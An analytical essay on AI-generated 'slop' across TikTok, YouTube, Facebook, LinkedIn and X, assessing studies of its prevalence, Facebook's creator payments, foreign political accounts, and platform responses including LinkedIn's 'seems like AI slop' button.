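The study offers some support for the brute-force idea. Of 140 different AI videos on TikTok, 121 came from what the researchers call "Agentic AI Accounts", which they describe as using automation to test algorithms through sheer quantity. But they put an account in this group if its ten latest posts were all AI imagery, which doesn't measure how often it posts or how much of the work is automated. The researchers also cite 404 Media for the idea, so their description doesn't independently confirm it. They found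 that TikTok users shared AI posts about 1.15 times as often as other posts, which could reflect enjoyment or shock.

Kapwing used new accounts instead. In its YouTube test, 104 of the first 500 Shorts were AI-generated. It counted 165 as "brainrot", meaning nonsensical, compulsive videos that may or may not be made with AI. Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report*, which has data from May 2026, classed 294 of the first 500 videos on a new TikTok account as AI slop. It also checked 10,742 videos on popular hashtag pages. Hutchinson (2026), in *Can social media platforms survive the flood of AI content?*, reports an estimate from the AI-detection company Pangram that 41% of LinkedIn posts showed signs of AI generation.

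| Source | What it counted | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Stanusch and colleagues, June 2025 | Top TikTok search results for chosen hashtags | About 25% |
| Kapwing, October 2025 | First 500 YouTube Shorts on one new account | 21% |
| Kapwing, May 2026 | First 500 TikTok videos on one new account | 59% |
| Kapwing, May 2026 | Videos on TikTok hashtag pages, by category | 1.3% (fashion) to 57.4% (children) |
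| Pangram, reported July 2026 | LinkedIn posts | 41% |

These figures measure different things, so they don't form a trend. Search results depend on which topics the researchers choose. A new account shows what a platform recommends when it has little data about the user. An established user's feed depends on what that person has watched and liked, which is why Stanusch and colleagues didn't use feeds. Pangram's estimate counts posts whether or not anyone saw them, and some may be by people who used a chatbot to tidy up their writing.

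Even a new account soon builds up a viewing history. A tester who pauses to decide whether a clip is AI-generated may be signalling interest in it. None of the first 16 Shorts in Kapwing's YouTube test was AI-generated. If the 104 AI clips had been scattered at random among the 500, there would have been about a 2% chance of seeing none in the first 16. The share may well have risen as the recommendations adapted to the tester's behaviour, although AI clips could also have arrived in clusters.

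*TikTok Shows 3x More AI Slop Than YouTube, Report Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes Kapwing's comparison of the two platforms. But each test used one account, and the tests took place seven months apart, so the gap may partly reflect timing or chance.

"Almost entirely drowned out" is too strong for most of these results. Even on Kapwing's TikTok account, about two videos in five were not AI slop, and the share of slop was below 2% in the fitness, music and fashion categories. The phrase does fit some parts of the site, such as #cartoonkids, where people had made only three of the 100 videos Kapwing checked.

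None of these studies shows whether human creators lost viewers, as they would if slop were drowning them out. That would require figures on their audiences before and after the slop arrived. The studies also don't show whether algorithms favour slop. If AI clips make up a fifth of both uploads and recommendations, volume alone could explain their presence in recommendations. Kapwing says only Google can tell which explanation is right for YouTube.

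### The harm missing from research on jobs

A year after the brute-force essay, Koebler argued in 404 Media's *AI Job Loss Research Ignores How AI Is Utterly Destroying the Internet* that research on AI and employment was overlooking this harm. He criticises studies that match AI's abilities to the tasks in existing jobs. His main example is a paper by Anthropic, which combines estimates of what language models could do with data on how people use its chatbot, Claude. Anthropic lists uses such as drafting business letters and debugging web applications, but not AI porn or AI slop, which Koebler considers among the most common uses of AI. He says they hurt journalists, musicians, adult performers and small businesses, partly by making their work harder to find.

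A study of whether AI can do a photographer's tasks could easily miss this. Even if no client replaces her with AI, she can lose customers because they can't find her pictures among thousands of generated ones. Slashdot ran an excerpt under the same headline, in which Koebler warns that AI tools can overwhelm a publishing system that "created untold millions of jobs". Estimating how many of those jobs are at risk would require before-and-after figures on human creators, which the feed studies lack.

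Koebler acknowledges that people may use Claude more than other AI tools for ordinary office work, and argues that a study of the labour market shouldn't extrapolate from a single tool. This caveat strengthens his case that the paper's scope is too narrow, but weakens his suggestion that researchers were too squeamish or embarrassed to discuss porn and slop, since Claude's usage data may contain relatively little of either.

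## Whether platforms are victims or sponsors of AI slop

Some sites are unwilling targets, as the targets of an attack normally are. When the link-sharing site Digg opened a test version, spammers and automated accounts found it within hours. *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn’s ‘seems like AI slop’ button* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Digg shut its app and laid off staff in March 2026, and that its chief executive said it needed time to deal with bots.

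Koebler argues that Facebook's owner, Meta, tolerated slop, paid people to make it and wanted more of it, so he doesn't see Facebook as a victim of this sort. These are separate accusations. Meta tolerated slop if it knew about the problem and could have done more to stop it. Creators' earnings can establish whether it paid them. Whether it wanted slop depends on its aims, because a company can end up paying for something it didn't intend to fund.

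### What Facebook put up with

Koebler argued in 404 Media's *Has Facebook Stopped Trying?*, published in June 2024, that Facebook was tolerating AI slop. In 2018 Zuckerberg had invited more than a dozen academics to dinners at his home to discuss harmful content. Six years later, several researchers who used to advise Facebook told Koebler they had lost touch with it. Danielle Citron, a law professor at the University of Virginia, had not worked with the company in any meaningful way since 2018. Sarah T. Roberts, who studies content moderation at UCLA, had not heard from it for about four years.

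Roberts thinks executives see moderation as a cost that they accept mainly to keep advertisers comfortable. Elon Musk cut moderation at X and publicly insulted the companies that stopped advertising there, yet X told its employees that 65% of advertisers had returned. Citron concluded that a platform that does nothing faces only a temporary backlash.

Meta replied that about 40,000 people worked on safety and security, up from 20,000 in 2018. That figure doesn't show how many of them dealt with spam, and a comparison with 2018 would hide any cuts made after a later peak. The researchers' evidence is also incomplete, because they showed that Meta had become more secretive but not that it was doing less.

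DiResta and Goldstein (2024), in *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth*, give a better idea of what Facebook could have noticed. They studied 125 pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images and had a median of 81,000 followers. They found the pages by searching for widely copied captions, such as "Made it with my own hands", and by following up user complaints, links between pages and recommendations in their own feeds. A sample collected this way can't show how common such pages were, and it probably missed pages whose images had no obvious errors.

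People outside Meta could see some of the warning signs. Fifty of the pages had changed their names, often from names about an entirely different subject. The stolen page Life Nature had about 9,400 followers under its old name, Rock the Nation USA, and gained more than 300,000 in a week under the new one. An AI-generated image of a kitchen, with small errors in the stove knobs and cabinet handles, drew 40 million views in the third quarter of 2023. The post appeared in Meta's public list of the 20 most viewed posts, although this doesn't prove that anyone at Meta recognised the image as AI-made.

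DiResta and Goldstein also found in Meta's own reports that recommended posts from strangers rose from 8% of feed views in the second quarter of 2021 to 24% in the third quarter of 2023.

Meta told the two researchers that it had reviewed the pages they had listed, acted against those engaged in inauthentic behaviour and demoted the clickbait sites they linked to. These measures targeted fake behaviour and bad links, so they didn't apply to an AI-generated image, such as a log cabin, on an honestly run page.

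Katie Notopoulos had asked in Business Insider (2024) why Facebook allowed AI slop. She noted that Meta stepped in only in specific cases, such as a hacked account or images of disfigured children, which probably broke other rules. She added that it was an election year and Facebook had bigger moderation concerns. Her explanation requires only that Meta tolerated images like shrimp Jesus because they were allowed and other problems came first, which falls well short of sponsoring them.

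### What Facebook paid for

The payments are much better documented. Facebook ran a creator program that paid users whose posts drew many views or reactions. According to Gizmodo's *Facebook’s Twisted Incentives Created Its AI Slop Era*, an account that posted consistently could be invited to join. Some posts earned a few cents and others hundreds of dollars, so people posted dozens of images a day, often from several accounts.

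404 Media's August 2024 investigation begins with Gyan Abhishek, one of the people who taught others to make money from AI slop. In a Hindi-language YouTube video, he points to an AI-generated picture of a starving old man covered in bugs and says Indian viewers are emotional and will like, comment on and share such images. He also shows a page of houses shaped like roosters, giraffes and mushrooms, whose visitors are mostly American. He says views from the United States earn more, so the page needs fewer of them.

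Other teachers sold guides on the online marketplaces Gumroad and Fiverr, or ran channels on the messaging app Telegram that supplied ready-made prompts. The tools ranged from a free image generator on a phone to software that posted automatically. This trade grew out of a Facebook spam business that predated AI images by years.

Abhishek says the picture of the old man drew 700 likes in two to four hours and "must have earned $100", because Facebook pays $100 for 1,000 likes. His own rate gives a lower figure:

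700 likes × $100 per 1,000 likes = $70

The rate of $100 per 1,000 likes is doubtful. Tangermann's *Investigation Finds Actual Source of All That AI Slop on Facebook* cites another YouTuber, Carry Techmind, who put it at $3 to $10, which would have earned the picture's creator $2.10 to $7. Koebler, who had seen several creators' payment pages, also thought the $100 rate was greatly exaggerated. People who make money by teaching others to produce AI slop have a reason to make it look lucrative.

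Still, a hit could pay well. One creator's earnings page listed $431 for a picture of a train made of leaves, and the interviewer remarked that people don't make that much in a month. At Techmind's rates, earning $431 would take roughly 43,000 to 144,000 likes. That is a lot but not impossible, since a picture of Jesus as a crab in DiResta and Goldstein's study drew 209,000 reactions.

Koebler tried making AI slop himself. He bought guides and an automation program called FewFeed, then posted pictures made with prompts from the tutorials, including one for a woman celebrating her 104th birthday with Jesus. This showed that a newcomer could get the tools and flood Facebook with images. But the page failed, as Willison notes, so it can't show how easily a beginner finds an audience or what Facebook pays for a hit. The evidence on pay comes from other people's accounts.

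Meta didn't deny paying. Its spokesperson said the company encourages creators to use AI tools for "high-quality content" and acts against those who use inauthentic engagement. Tangermann reports that Meta also said many of the images broke no rules, and that the program was working as intended as long as nobody used bots to boost them. Meta thereby conceded most of Koebler's point about payment. The program rewarded reactions, and the picture of the bug-covered man got them, so nobody had to trick Facebook into paying for it.

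It is less clear how much slop the program caused. Many of the spam pages in DiResta and Goldstein's sample sent visitors to websites full of ads, and some of the scam pages offered products that didn't exist. In *Shrimp, slop, spam*, DiResta writes that she and Goldstein also suspected some owners of building up pages to sell. She credits 404 Media and the BBC with going further than the study could, by contacting the owners and confirming that many wanted to make money. But people outside Meta don't know what share of the bonuses went to slop, or how many of these pages would have kept running without the bonuses.

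### Foreign accounts and American politics

Koebler extended the argument to other platforms in November 2025, after X began showing where accounts were based. "Ivanka News" turned out to be in Nigeria, "MAGA Nadine" in Morocco and "Barron Trump News" in Macedonia. In 404 Media's *America's Polarization Has Become the World's Side Hustle*, he writes that payment programs are "almost entirely to blame" for such accounts and that free AI tools have made them easier to run.

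Money is a likely motive. Darren Linvill, who studies influence campaigns at Clemson University, says in Michigan Public (2025) that most cases are probably "just people engaging in capitalism", since an account can earn more by posing as American. Axios' *X's new location feature exposes political accounts based outside the U.S* (2025) also names X's revenue sharing as a possible motive, and Fortune (2025) reports no evidence tying the newly exposed accounts to foreign states. Pixel Envy's *Elon Musk-Themed A.I. Slop* quotes Koebler recalling that a Facebook spammer told him in 2024 that he planned to move into "American news". An Indian tutor's channel later filled with lessons on making "USA CHANNELS".

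But an account's location doesn't show that X pays the account or that AI wrote its posts. The location may also be misleading, because the person running the account may be travelling or using software that disguises where they are. And foreigners were already making money from fake American politics in 2016, when Macedonian teenagers used Facebook to send readers to their own websites, where they earned money from Google's ads. Payment programs make this business easier by removing the need for a website. Supporting the words "almost entirely" would require showing that most of these accounts were enrolled in a payment program and would have stopped without the money.

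### What the platforms did later

Platforms have since taken some steps against slop, so it is harder to accuse them of simply tolerating it. According to Tubefilter (2026), Facebook began acting in the first half of 2025 against repetitive and low-quality posts, reuploaded videos and accounts that impersonate real creators. Rules against copying work poorly against AI slop, because a newly generated picture may have no original for the software to match.

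AI hoaxes were still doing well on Facebook that August. In *Celebrity slop*, Silverman (2025) identified more than 100 foreign-run pages that used AI to spread false stories about celebrities. One page drew over 200,000 reactions, comments and shares by claiming that the hosts Stephen Colbert and Rachel Maddow were planning a show together. Silverman links the success of these pages to Meta's decision to relax its moderation.

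In July 2025, YouTube clarified that channels built on mass-produced or repetitive videos cannot earn a share of its advertising revenue, and said this had long been its policy. The July rule governs payment, so a channel can lose that income and keep its videos up. In January 2026, YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, named reducing low-quality AI content as a priority for the year. Kapwing tested YouTube three months after the July rule, but without a similar test from before it, the results can't show whether the share of AI clips had gone up or down.

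LinkedIn has published the most specific result. At the end of July 2026, it added a "Seems like AI slop" button, which 404 Media's *LinkedIn Introduces a 'Seems Like AI Slop' Button* presents as a response to 404 Media's reporting. LinkedIn's product chief, Hari Srinivasan, said the clicks would help the company tune its models because the meaning of slop keeps changing. More than a million people used the button in its first two weeks. Srinivasan then reported that members were seeing 40% less of what LinkedIn classifies as slop than a few weeks earlier.

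This is encouraging, but LinkedIn both decides what counts as slop and reports the result. Posts that its software misses would not appear in the figure. The button was also only one of several changes. The Next Web's *LinkedIn now has a ‘Seems like AI slop’ button* reports that LinkedIn began a crackdown on generic AI posts in May. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button* that the company also stepped up its bot detection and removed "enhance your post", its own tool for rewriting posts with AI. Through that tool, LinkedIn had been helping to produce the kind of writing it was now asking people to report.

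Snapchat's new rule more directly addresses the mechanism behind Koebler's brute-force argument. That week, the company said it would stop recommending fully AI-generated videos in Spotlight, its feed of clips from across the app. People can still post these videos, but posting a hundred of them achieves little if Snapchat shows none of them to strangers. Snapchat exempted videos that people edit with its own AI tools.

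### Whether Meta wants more of it

In Meta's *Third Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call* (2024), by contrast, Zuckerberg told investors in October that he expected to add to feeds "a whole new category of content" that AI would generate, summarise or assemble. He said feeds had begun with posts from friends and then added posts from creators whom users might not follow. Koebler had already concluded that Meta "actively likes" AI spam, and he took the remarks as confirmation. In 404 Media's *Zuckerberg*, he described the result as a social network that is no longer social.

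Koebler's article also makes a mistake that matters for the argument. After describing AI spam, AI influencers and people who copy clips from other sites, he writes that "this content and this system, Meta said", had raised time spent on Facebook by 8% and on Instagram by 6%. Zuckerberg had actually credited "improvements to our AI-driven feed and video recommendations". That AI is the software that chooses which posts to show, and those could include videos that people filmed themselves. Meta therefore credited the system but not AI-made content. Some of the extra time may have gone to slop, since better predictions of what holds attention could favour a horrifying picture as easily as a friend's holiday photos, but the figures can't show how much.

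On the same call, Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, said Instagram was trying to promote original posts, which made up more than 60% of its recommendations in the United States. Zuckerberg guessed that AI-generated content would have no big effect on the business in 2025. He was describing a plan for new products that would offer AI-made material, which doesn't prove that Meta welcomed what spammers were already posting.

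Meta's later products leave less doubt that it wants AI-made material in general. At the end of 2024, Meta executive Connor Hayes told the *Financial Times* that AI characters would have profiles and post on its platforms much as people do. In July 2026 the company launched the image generator Muse Image and previewed a video generator, Muse Video. Zuckerberg told investors that the two would "dramatically expand the universe of content that people can discover" (Quiroz-Gutierrez). Whether this means Meta wants slop depends on how slop is defined. Meta presumably hopes people will make things worth watching, but tools that make content quickly and cheaply for a recommendation feed will also suit people who want to post in bulk.

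Koebler also suspects that Meta aims to target slop at users in more or less the same way as ads, as Nick Heer summarises it in *You Are Just a Guest on Meta's A.I.-Filled Platforms* on his blog Pixel Envy. The advertising part already exists. Meta said in October 2024 that more than a million advertisers had used its generative tools to make over 15 million ads in a month, and Li said the tools would let businesses customise ads at scale. An advertiser can try many versions of an ad and keep the ones that sell. Doing the same with entertainment would mean generating clips to suit each viewer. Zuckerberg's statements are compatible with that but don't describe it, so this part of Koebler's case remains a forecast.

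### Whether the bet pays

Heer expects Meta to make a great deal of money and then to "disintegrate", because nobody wants to spend so much time around "a thin veneer over robots". Ryan Broderick, who writes the newsletter Garbage Day, reaches a similar conclusion in *An AI-generated internet is boring actually* (Broderick, 2026). He argues that a post means something because a person put it there and because what people share reflects what they care about. If AI fills the feed, posts will lose that meaning and eventually "people will just stop logging on".

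Meta created its first AI profiles in 2023. 404 Media's *Meta's AI Profiles Are Indistinguishable From Terrible Spam That Took Over Facebook* reports that users almost universally ignored them. The profiles stopped posting in April 2024. When people rediscovered them after Hayes's interview and complained, Meta deleted the remaining ones.

Koebler treats the failure of a deal between Disney and OpenAI as another sign of this lack of interest. Disney had planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and to show its subscribers short videos that fans made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator. About three months after the announcement, OpenAI closed Sora and Disney withdrew. 404 Media's *Disney's Sora Disaster Shows AI Will Not Revolutionize Hollywood* cites this as evidence that no one wants slop on a product they pay for.

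The deal is weak evidence for that, because it fell through before Disney let anyone make a video with its characters, so its subscribers never had the chance to reject such videos. The Ankler (2026) attributes Sora's end to costs of $15 million a day, collapsing retention and the lack of a real business model, while Defector describes a turn towards products for businesses. The fall in retention suggests that people tired of Sora itself. But OpenAI had to pay for the computing behind every clip, whereas Facebook can show ads beside slop that somebody else made.

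Boredom is also a greater risk for a paid service, so slop could fail on Disney's service and still make money for Meta. A Disney subscriber who dislikes the videos can cancel, while Meta can still show ads to a Facebook user who stares at a horrible picture in disbelief.

AI slop still draws an audience. The two biggest slop channels in Kapwing's report had about two billion views each. These numbers are evidence that people will watch slop, but they are consistent with Heer's forecast, in which the profits come first. They also don't show whether people who see a lot of slop use a site less a year later. A platform could find out by showing a random group of users much less AI material for several months and comparing how often they and other users return. LinkedIn and Snapchat have now changed what all their users see, which will give them a rougher answer.
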